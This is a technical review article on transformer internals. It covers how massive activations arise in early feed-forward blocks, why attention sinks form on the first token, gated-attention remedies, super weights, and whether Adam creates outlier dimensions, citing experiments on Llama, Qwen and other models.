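For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, the team found that SiLU changes its input very little. Each entry of the intermediate vector is then a product of two linear functions of h, so doubling h quadruples the output. Each output coordinate k has its own matrix of coefficients for these products. For most coordinates that matrix is small. For the few that become massive, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, and the output simplifies to

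output at coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here s is a fixed unit vector. The block responds strongly only to hidden states that point along s or directly against it, so the team calls it a directional quadratic amplifier.

Suppose λ is 0.8. The normalized hidden state in Llama 2 7B has length √4,096, or 64. If the cosine between h and s is 0.9, then s · h is 57.6 and the output is about 2,650. If the cosine is 0.1, the output is only about 33. The output depends on the square of s · h, so a ninefold difference in the cosine produces an 81-fold difference in the output.

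The massive coordinates all share nearly the same s, so they become extreme together. Their values keep a fixed ratio because (s · h)² cancels when one is divided by the other. This fits the earlier measurements in Llama 2 7B, where the ratio of the two main values stayed close to −1.7.

The cancelling blocks have similarly large coefficient matrices at the same coordinates. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) also attributes the sudden decay to negative eigenvalues in a late layer.

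This mechanism explains how trained models produce massive activations efficiently, but such a feed-forward block isn't required. When Shangwen Sun's team retrained models with simpler blocks or with attention alone, massive activations still built up over several layers, though they were smaller.

### Why the first token?

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the softmax always gives it a weight of 1 on itself. The attention block therefore multiplies the first token's normalized hidden state by the same matrix in every prompt. For later tokens, the output also depends on the tokens before them.

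Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that this fixed matrix moves first tokens towards the direction s. To test how general the effect is, they put each token in a model's vocabulary in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there. Across seven models the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, while the same tokens rarely developed them in later positions. The tokens that didn't develop them in the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their starting values.

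The algebra explains why the model processes the first token the same way in every prompt, but not why one matrix should send almost every word in the same direction. The evidence that it does comes from the vocabulary test.

Periods and newlines develop massive activations by becoming partly isolated from other tokens. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains in RMSNorm, so their vectors are longer than those of other tokens after normalization. Early attention heads then make each of these tokens attend mostly to itself, much as a first token does. Wang et al. found that first tokens and later tokens reach their large values by different routes. Both findings could hold if those routes produce activations in the same direction.

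Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest why training would favour placing massive activations on the first token and on punctuation. The first token is the only one visible from every position in a sequence, so it is a reliable place to store a constant. Punctuation carries little meaning, so overwriting its hidden state loses little information. A delay of a few layers before the massive activations appear would also give the model time to copy any meaning the token has to other positions.

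### How normalization produces a fixed vector

When RMSNorm rescales the hidden state of an affected token for the next block, it removes most of what distinguished that token from other affected tokens.

In Llama 2 7B, the two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, which give a hidden state a length of about 2,970 even if every other coordinate is ordinary. RMSNorm scales that length down to 64, which turns the two large values into 55 and −33 and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. A first token "Paris" and a first token "the" still differ at the other 4,094 coordinates, but those differences are now tiny. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of affected tokens in this model pointed in different directions before block 4 and in almost the same direction afterwards, with cosines close to 1.

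An attention head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, so the key is approximately 55 times one column of the matrix minus 33 times another, whatever the token. Since the columns are learned weights, the key is effectively a learned constant. Shangwen Sun's team calls such hidden states implicit parameters. Attention sinks can form when the queries of other tokens match these constant keys.

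This also suggests why zeroing the massive values does so much damage. Without them, RMSNorm would rescale the remaining coordinates to ordinary size, so later blocks would receive an input that looks like an ordinary word's instead of the constant they had always received.

It is less clear whether the constant vector also hurts model performance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that it makes attention too rigid. Before each later attention block, they set the affected token's coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains to zero. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the coordinates this way raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of masking without retraining slightly lowered all five reported scores. When they instead masked the coordinates with the largest values, Qwen3-4B's accuracy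 on a science test fell from 87% to 29%, in line with the earlier zeroing experiments.

### A single layer or a single coordinate?

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer in each model, which they call the massive emergence layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). They agree with the New York University team that an early feed-forward block produces the values, that the residual stream carries them forward, and that the hidden state hardly changes between inputs. Their inputs ranged from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000 and included mathematics, logic and ordinary prose.

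In one account, RMSNorm plays a large role in creating massive activations. RMSNorm rescales the vector, then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. At layer 7, the first token's hidden state is concentrated on coordinates with large gains, so its normalized vector is much longer than those of the other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

Much of this difference comes from how the matrices are defined. Shangwen Sun and colleagues include the gains in their weight matrices, which gives the same result as multiplying h by the gains and then by a weight matrix. Their direction s can therefore reflect the large gains that Shi's team measured separately.

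Removing parts of the trained model gave less clear results. Without the normalization before the feed-forward block in layer 7, massive activations still appeared throughout the network but were much smaller. That test removes both the rescaling and the gains, so it doesn't separate their effects. Without the feed-forward block itself, the first token still developed large values in the middle layers, though they faded later. Some other block can apparently produce part of the effect, and the New York University team found two such blocks in Qwen2.5 7B.

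The two papers also describe the end of the network differently. Shi and colleagues report that massive activations reappear in the last two layers but don't explain why, whereas Shangwen Sun's team reports that late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, a larger model from the same family, the cancelling blocks are in the last two layers. A cancelling block's output is huge, and a plot of that output's length would not show its reversed sign, so the reappearance Shi and colleagues report may be the cancellation.

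Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the origin further to a single coordinate of the block's input, number 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four. No other coordinate of the first token's input reached 2.

They also fed the block random vectors. The output had massive values when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

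Mao's team also tested the assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, and found that it roughly held in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Shangwen Sun's team had based its detailed analysis on Llama 2 7B and noted that the details differ in other models.

The output still grows quadratically after this correction. A large input coordinate x makes some entries strongly positive, which SiLU passes, and others strongly negative, which SiLU suppresses. The entries that pass are still products of two linear functions. Mao and colleagues prove that the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In these models, that vector is built from one to three columns of W_down, which are concentrated on the coordinates that become massive.

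Their intervention, however, suggests that coordinate 894 is not the only trigger. They overwrote its value for the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed at its usual 0.89 for any value down to −2.5, which covers the whole range they saw in ordinary tokens. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If massive activations attract this attention, the rest of the first token's hidden state must be able to trigger the block without coordinate 894. A direction spread over several coordinates fits that result better than coordinate 894 alone, although the random-vector test shows that this coordinate has a strong effect.

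The papers mostly agree on where the values first appear. In the table, layers are counted from 1, and each contains two blocks.

| Model | Mingjie Sun and colleagues | Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 4 and 5 | 4 | – |
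| Qwen2.5 32B | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 7 | 7 | – |

Mao's team tested descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, not the original models. The papers clearly disagree about the 8B Llama models, where Shi's team reports that massive activations emerge four layers later than the other teams do. Shi's team also reports that they emerge at layer 6 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. None of the four papers shows why training produces massive activations at a particular coordinate or layer.

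### Super weights

If one block writes the massive activations through a few columns of W_down, damaging a single entry there could break a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found such entries, which they call super weights, without starting from the amplifier. Removing just one raised perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

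*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that the super weight in Llama 2 7B is at row 2533 and column 7890 of an early W_down matrix. Row 2533 writes to one of the two coordinates where Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations. Column 7890 is one of the two columns that Mao and colleagues found to dominate the output of the amplifying block. The matrix has about 45 million entries, so coincidence is very unlikely. Removing this weight should remove much of the massive activation at coordinate 2533, which would do similar damage to zeroing that activation directly.

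Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on five models at the positions Yu's team had published. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, including a 4,400-fold increase in OLMo-7B. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. The amplifier account would predict this, because a large weight in W_down matters only if the intermediate value it multiplies is also large.

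Another of their results fits less well with the idea that massive activations come from a single early block. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest feed-forward outputs on all 1,000 texts tested, but these weights were spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16. Some of them may produce outputs that are large for their layer without being massive.

Super weights were also poor targets for fine-tuning. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on a science test fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the W_down matrices raised accuracy to 64%.

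### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Earlier research described outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose values are unusually large for most tokens. A massive activation, by contrast, is a single value at one coordinate for one token. For example, coordinate 1415 of Llama 2 7B is extreme for the first token and the first period but ordinary for nearly every other token.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used a definition from Tim Dettmers and co-authors, under which a coordinate must exceed 6 in magnitude for more than 6% of tokens in more than a quarter of the layers. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none had massive activations. The definition makes overlap unlikely. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so extreme values at two tokens aren't enough for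 a coordinate to qualify.

LLaDA-8B has an unusually strong outlier dimension. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that coordinate 3848 is large at every position, up to five times the size of the next-largest outlier, and that removing it makes the model produce repetitive loops whatever the prompt. Every token in LLaDA can attend to the whole passage, whereas the first token in Llama or Qwen can attend only to itself. That may be why LLaDA's large value appears at every position instead of on a few tokens.

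## Why does so much attention go to the first token, and what architectural changes followed?

In most trained language models, the first token of a text receives a large share of the attention in most heads, whatever word it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Normalization turns massive activations into a constant vector that heads can easily attend to, but this doesn't explain why training would direct so much attention to a token that is usually irrelevant. The usual explanation for that starts with the softmax.

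### Heads that do nothing

Attention weights in a row sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of attention at every token, even when no earlier token is relevant. For example, a head that links closing brackets to opening ones has nothing to look up at an ordinary word. If it spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all earlier value vectors to the residual stream, which would be noise for later blocks.

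A head can avoid this by putting its weight on a token with a short value vector. If 95% of the weight falls on a value of length 0.1 and the other 5% on values of length 10, the head's output has length at most about 0.6, compared with up to 10 for a head that attends only to the longer values. Such a head is a no-op on that input because it adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) found this pattern in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The paper examines why transformers develop extreme activations, which make them hard to run in 8-bit arithmetic. More than 97% of the extreme values in BERT's last layers fell on periods, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. An attention head connected to the coordinate with the most extreme values put almost all of its weight on those same tokens, and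 their value vectors were small. The same was true of uninformative background patches in a vision transformer.

Bondarenko and colleagues argue that no-op heads drive the extreme values. If 1,000 other tokens have a logit of 0, the sink needs a logit of 11.5 to get 99% of the weight, 16.1 to get 99.99%, and an infinite logit to get all of it. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the sink's logit and the others. Because normalization rescales the hidden state before the logits are computed, the previous feed-forward block has to produce a very large value to preserve that gap.

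### Keeping the first four tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while studying how a model could generate text for hours. Such a model can't keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory, and keeping only the most recent ones fails badly. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. When the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

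Dropping a sink does this much damage because the softmax redistributes the sink's weight over the remaining tokens. If the sink held 90% of the weight, every other weight becomes ten times larger, and a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a vector with a large norm.

Keeping one opening token was enough for three of the four models in a further test, but Llama 2 7B needed more. Its perplexity was 3,360 with no opening tokens kept, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspect that several tokens share the role because the training texts didn't all begin with the same token. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps four. It ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times faster than recomputing the recent context at every step. It doesn't extend the model's memory, because the model can't use text that has left the window.

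"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested its explanation for the attention to the first token by training 160-million-parameter models with and without a learned placeholder token at the start of every text. Keeping only the first token and the recent ones gave a perplexity of 18.01 for the model with the placeholder and 18.49 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model needed two opening tokens to reach 18.05.

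Vision researchers arrived at a similar remedy in the same year. Timothée Darcet and co-authors found that vision transformers were using some redundant image patches as storage. They added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input so that the model no longer had to overwrite patches. Registers and learned sink tokens both give the model a place to put surplus attention, and neither carries content of its own.

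### Letting attention add up to less than one

Evan Miller proposed a more direct change in 2023, in a post arguing that the softmax formula is off by one:

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

where x stands for the logits. The extra 1 in the denominator allows a row to add up to almost nothing. Ten tokens with logits of −5 receive about 6% of a unit of attention between them, while ten tokens with logits of 2 receive 99%. The formula is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero.

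In Xiao and colleagues' test of the formula, the model still relied on its opening tokens, with a perplexity of 19.90 when one token was kept and 18.01 when four were. The first token is also still a sink in the middle layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, even though each head has a learned sink logit that absorbs attention without contributing a value. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, suspect that these models also need a constant to add to the hidden state, which a sink without a value can't provide. That would fit the finding that massive activations act as biases.

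Bondarenko and colleagues offered two other remedies. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) × weight + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head can then output zero by spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens, which doesn't require large logits. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so they stop pushing the logits apart. However, a head can no longer average evenly over more than 34 tokens, which could matter in long texts.

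Training BERT from scratch with this change reduced its largest activation from 735 to 20 and improved perplexity slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. After conversion to 8 bits, perplexity was 4.55, compared with 1,294 for the ordinary model. With γ = −0.003, the largest activation was still 688. This smaller setting may have failed because the texts had at most 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention gives each token at least about 0.008, which is above the cut-off of 0.003.

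Their second remedy is gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on the attending token's hidden state, so the gate can switch a head off without a sink. When each head uses one gate value per token, the gates make up less than 0.009% of BERT's parameters.

Xiangming Gu and co-authors later found that sinks appear during pre-training and persist through instruction tuning. They attribute sinks to the softmax's normalization and describe them as key biases, which hold surplus attention without carrying information. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, reduced the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of Pythia models and found that sinks and massive activations had both emerged by around step 1,000 of 143,000.

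### The Qwen team's gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates on a much larger scale. The team, led by Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants. Some were mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which each token used about 2.5 billion, and others were dense models with 1.7 billion. They trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The general form is

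Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is the quantity to be gated, X is the normalized hidden state, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. Qiu and colleagues placed the gate after the queries, the keys, the values, the attention output of each head, or the final output matrix.

Gating each head's attention output worked best. In the mixture-of-experts model, it lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 after 400 billion tokens of training. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Gating the queries, the keys or the final output barely helped.

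The best gate added 201 million parameters, so the team also enlarged the baseline in other ways. Adding query heads, key–value heads or experts lowered perplexity only to between 5.953 and 5.979. A smaller gate, with one number per head, lowered it to 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters. However, on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, the model with extra experts scored 63.2%, compared with 62.2% for the gated model.

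| Gate in the 15-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Attention output, one factor per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Attention output, one factor per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Attention output, factors shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
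| Attention output, factors that ignore the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Attention output, factors between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

To reduce the attention sink, the gate had to be able to close, since a version whose value never went below 0.5 left the sink almost intact. The gate also had to differ between heads and respond to the input. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed.

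The stability results come from the dense models, where the team narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count equal. With 48 layers and 1 trillion training tokens, the ungated model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008. The gated model trained normally at that rate and reached a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at its highest successful rate, 0.0053. In a shorter run of 400 billion tokens, the ungated model did not diverge at 0.008, but its perplexity was 9.195, compared with 7.421 at a lower rate. Normalizing the output of each block reduced the perplexity at 0.008 to 7.407, which was almost no improvement over the lower rate.

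Qiu and colleagues also report far fewer loss spikes with gating in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Perplexity improved only slightly, from 6.180 to 6.130. They think gating may help stability because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit training, but they don't test this separately.

Gating made little difference to performance on long texts until Qiu and colleagues extended the models beyond their training length. After training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the ungated model scored 79.5. When the team extended both to 128,000 tokens by changing how positions are encoded, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. This may be because sinks depend on a finely balanced set of logits that the new encoding disturbs, while a gate doesn't need such a balance. The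 team acknowledges that it has no rigorous explanation.

### Why the gate helps

Removing the sink accounts for only part of the improvement. A head's value and output matrices have no non-linear step between them, so they act as one matrix of limited rank. A gate between them adds non-linearity, as do simpler changes. Normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847 and achieved about two thirds of the gate's gain. The gate that stayed above 0.5 achieved nearly half of the gain with the sink still in place.

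When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a common pattern across positions. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured the gate's effect on the signal by comparing outputs before and after the gate in a trained 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. After they put all coordinates on the same scale, patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their variance, and other patterns kept 94.5%. With one averaged factor for all coordinates of a head, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the selectivity comes from gating each coordinate separately. Without the rescaling, both kinds of pattern kept only 4% to 5% of their strength, so in absolute terms the gate shrank them about equally.

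Kim and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as a released model with this gate. Shen and Shen (2026) also name it in *Gated Sparse Attention* and note that the Qwen team's paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Shen and Shen also report that gating cut loss spikes from 12.3 to 0.8 per 100,000 steps, but their experiments are not a convincing replication. They describe a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a public dataset, yet its results match the Qwen team's figures for the 15-billion-parameter model. With the gate, perplexity falls from 6.03 to 5.76, first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations from 1,053 to 94. Separate training runs on different models are unlikely to agree this closely.

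Better support comes from *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), where gated attention beat both ordinary attention and a learned sink at every model size tested. But gating didn't balance the work across heads, since the imbalance between busy and idle heads rose sharply early in training in the gated models and gradually in the others.

Gates can't be added to a finished model without retraining, and little is known about how they evolve during training, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). They also act after the softmax, so the attention weights are still computed as before. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each head's attention weights directly. In models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, combining this method with a gate gave better average accuracy and lower training loss than the gate alone.

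### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Since massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens, researchers have asked whether one causes the other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations produce sinks. In trained models, they removed only the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the layers where massive activations emerge. In Llama 3 8B, removing it in the first layer alone reduced the share of heads with a sink to zero throughout the network. That share is normally between 85% and 100% in the middle layers. Similar interventions on Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M required several layers.

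Part of their argument is a mathematical proof that if one token's hidden state is far longer than the others, the hidden states taken together must lie mostly along one direction. For example, if the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others, at least 91% of the total squared length lies in that direction. Nothing comparable forces heads to attend to the long vector. As the first token's vector grew longer from layer to layer, the entropy that measures how widely the hidden states spread over different directions fell almost in step (a correlation of −0.9). The share of sink heads tracked the vector's length less closely (a correlation of 0.58). Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention models in which sinks survived the intervention.

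Shangwen Sun and colleagues came to a different conclusion after training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, then repeating the run with one design choice changed at a time. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads in which the first token receives more than a set amount of attention. Their baseline looks similar to the Qwen team's 46.7%, but the two aren't comparable because the Qwen figure is an average share of attention.

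| Change to the 7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
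| Gate that depends on the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Sandwich normalization rescales each block's input, and also its output before adding it to the residual stream. This keeps any one block from writing an enormous value. It cut the largest activation by a factor of seven but barely changed the attention sinks. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the rest. It almost eliminated massive activations, yet sinks became more common. The network still used the first token as a reference point, through some mechanism that didn't need extreme values.

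When the loss covered only positions from 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell to 13% while the largest activation rose tenfold. The two measures also diverged when the feed-forward block was changed. An attention-only network had a sink ratio of 73.9% but a largest activation of only 637.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Removing the massive activations from a trained model disrupts its sinks, because its heads' query and key matrices were trained to match one constant vector that is now missing. But a model retrained without massive activations learns another way to form sinks. Massive activations are therefore how current pre-norm models usually form sinks, but they aren't necessary.

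Sinks could also cause massive activations during training, as Bondarenko and colleagues proposed. In a recent version of this idea, described by Kim and colleagues, sinks concentrate the gradient on the first token's value vector, and massive activations grow in response because RMSNorm makes the gradient of a long vector smaller. This could explain why massive activations vanish when RMSNorm is removed. It fits less well with the run that had few sinks but activations of 38,470.

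### Do sinks do useful work?

Gate experiments by the New York University team suggest that sinks serve a purpose. A gate computed from the current hidden state nearly eliminated them, whether it had one factor per coordinate or one per head. A fixed gate didn't, and gates computed only from a token's position or its embedding left sink ratios of 41% and 31%, respectively. A gate with one factor shared by all heads also left 31%. If sinks let individual heads switch off depending on the context, only a gate that can do the same would replace them.

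When sink heads attend to anything other than the sink, they attend mostly to nearby tokens. Shangwen Sun's team argues that sinks help these heads ignore distant text when it doesn't help prediction, and that short contexts in training encourage this. In the context-length experiments, sinks collapsed when the loss excluded early positions, but the maximum text length made little difference. With early positions included, the sink ratio was 42% for texts of at most 256 tokens and 46% for texts of at most 4,096.

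Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that sinks play a related role by limiting mixing, the averaging across tokens that can make all their hidden states alike. They found that attention is spread widely in roughly the first fifth of the network, that sinks then dominate, and that heads attend to specific nearby positions near the end. Across 20,000 passages of web text, sink strength in the middle layers varied with the passage, while mixing in the early layers hardly did. The variation in sink strength supports the idea that heads switch off depending on context, since a fixed artefact of the architecture wouldn't vary this way.

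A model does not necessarily need sinks in particular, since the gated 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.0 with almost none. Sinks can also hurt performance, as the Qwen team's results at 128,000 tokens suggest. They build up in looped transformers, which run the same blocks several times. In *LT2* (2026), the first token's share of attention grew from one pass to the next because each pass starts from hidden states that already contain the sink from the previous one.

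### Sink strength as a sign of healthy training

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also propose that the sink ratio indicates how well optimization is going. When they varied only the learning rate, the ratio was highest where perplexity was lowest. The ratio was 18.6% at a rate of 0.000075 (perplexity 11.8), 51.5% at 0.0006 (perplexity 10.0), and 39.2% at 0.0012. Turning off weight decay lowered the ratio to 33.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.4, and setting Adam's memory for squared gradients too long lowered the ratio to 20.9%, with a perplexity of 10.7. Doubling the training tokens raised the ratio to 63.3% and improved perplexity to 9.5. The size of massive activations did not follow this pattern, reaching 12,275 without weight decay but only 1,848 with twice the tokens.

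One result in the same set contradicts the proposal. When the team kept the learning rate at 0.0003 instead of letting it decay, the sink ratio rose to 56.8% but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. They list this setting among the favourable ones, although its perplexity matches that of the poorly chosen Adam setting. The sink ratio may partly measure how far the weights have moved, which a constant learning rate increases whether or not the model improves.

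Comparisons between designs are even less reliable. A network whose feed-forward blocks were single linear layers had a sink ratio of 58.9% and a perplexity of 12.5, the worst of any design the team tried. Gated models had almost no sinks and did slightly better than the baseline. The sink ratio also varied with head size, from 4.1% with 32 heads of 8 dimensions each to 46.0% with heads of 128 dimensions. The team thinks small heads lack the room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

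An engineer could still use the sink ratio to compare runs of one ungated design with the same schedule. Perplexity on held-out text compares them more directly, so the ratio would be worth logging only if it showed a bad setting earlier, which none of these experiments tested.

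## Does the optimizer create outlier dimensions?

Unlike massive activations and attention sinks, outlier dimensions affect most tokens. They are puzzling because nothing in a transformer's equations seems to make one coordinate special. When individual coordinates behave differently from arbitrary directions, researchers say that the representation has a privileged basis. The main suspected cause is Adam, because it scales each parameter's step separately.

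### Why no coordinate should stand out

Each block reads the residual stream through learned matrices and writes to it through others. Suppose you turn every hidden state h by the same rotation matrix R, which changes directions but not lengths. If you also multiply every writing matrix by R and every reading matrix by the inverse rotation Rᵀ, the two cancel:

(W_read Rᵀ)(R h) = W_read h

The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every text, although its coordinates hold different numbers. RMSNorm preserves this symmetry if it has one learned gain for the whole vector, because it divides by the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. The usual version has a separate gain for each coordinate, which breaks the symmetry slightly.

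The two models have the same loss, so you would expect training to place features in arbitrary directions. A feature of length 100 in a hidden state of 1,280 numbers would then change a typical coordinate by about 100/√1,280, or 2.8. A random direction is very unlikely to put most of the feature in one coordinate.

### Adam's steps depend on the axes

This argument carries over to training only if the optimizer respects the symmetry too. Plain gradient descent does. If the parameters w have gradient g, the rotated parameters Rw have gradient Rg, and the next step leads to

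Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

If the parameters and the loss function are rotated together, a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches the original next position, rotated in the same way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls this property rotational equivariance and proves it for SGD. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies it to transformers. If two networks differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and see the same data in the same order, they produce the same outputs throughout training with SGD. With Adam, their outputs diverge.

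Adam's step, unlike gradient descent's, depends on the coordinate system, as an example with two parameters shows. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. Ignoring the minus sign, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of η(1, 0). Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Gradient descent's step rotates with it and keeps its length, but Adam's step becomes η(1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

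The direction of the step can also change. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), Adam steps by η(1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again steps by η(1, 1). Turning this step back by 45 degrees gives η(1.41, 0), which changes only one of the original parameters, while the step without rotation changes both.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the effect of rotating the coordinates on a small matrix-fitting task. The rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result only by rounding error. Swapping coordinates or flipping their signs made no difference to Adam, since it applies the same scaling rule to every coordinate. Over twelve instances of the task, Adam recovered the target about equally well with and without the rotation.

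Adam's dependence on the axes therefore doesn't explain why large values would gather on a few of them. In the example, Adam moved farther along the diagonal than along an axis.

### Ruling out other causes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic investigated the cause of outlier dimensions in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They started from Tim Dettmers' finding that some coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. They tested their own model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280-dimensional hidden states, on about 131,000 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one value above 6.

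Because that threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy-tailed a set of values is:

kurtosis = mean of (x − average)⁴ / [mean of (x − average)²]²

Researchers computed kurtosis over the coordinates of one token's hidden state and averaged it over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates are such draws and one more is 20 standard deviations from zero, the kurtosis is about 74. A value well above 3 is therefore a sign of a privileged basis. A value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features themselves could be normally distributed. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

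The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to them, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as expected from the argument.

The researchers first suspected LayerNorm, because it scales each coordinate by its own gain. A model with a single gain for all coordinates and no mean subtraction performed just as well, but its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. They next suspected rounding. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the finished model, which mixes the coordinates, its loss of about 3.02 nats rose by much less than the usual difference between random seeds.

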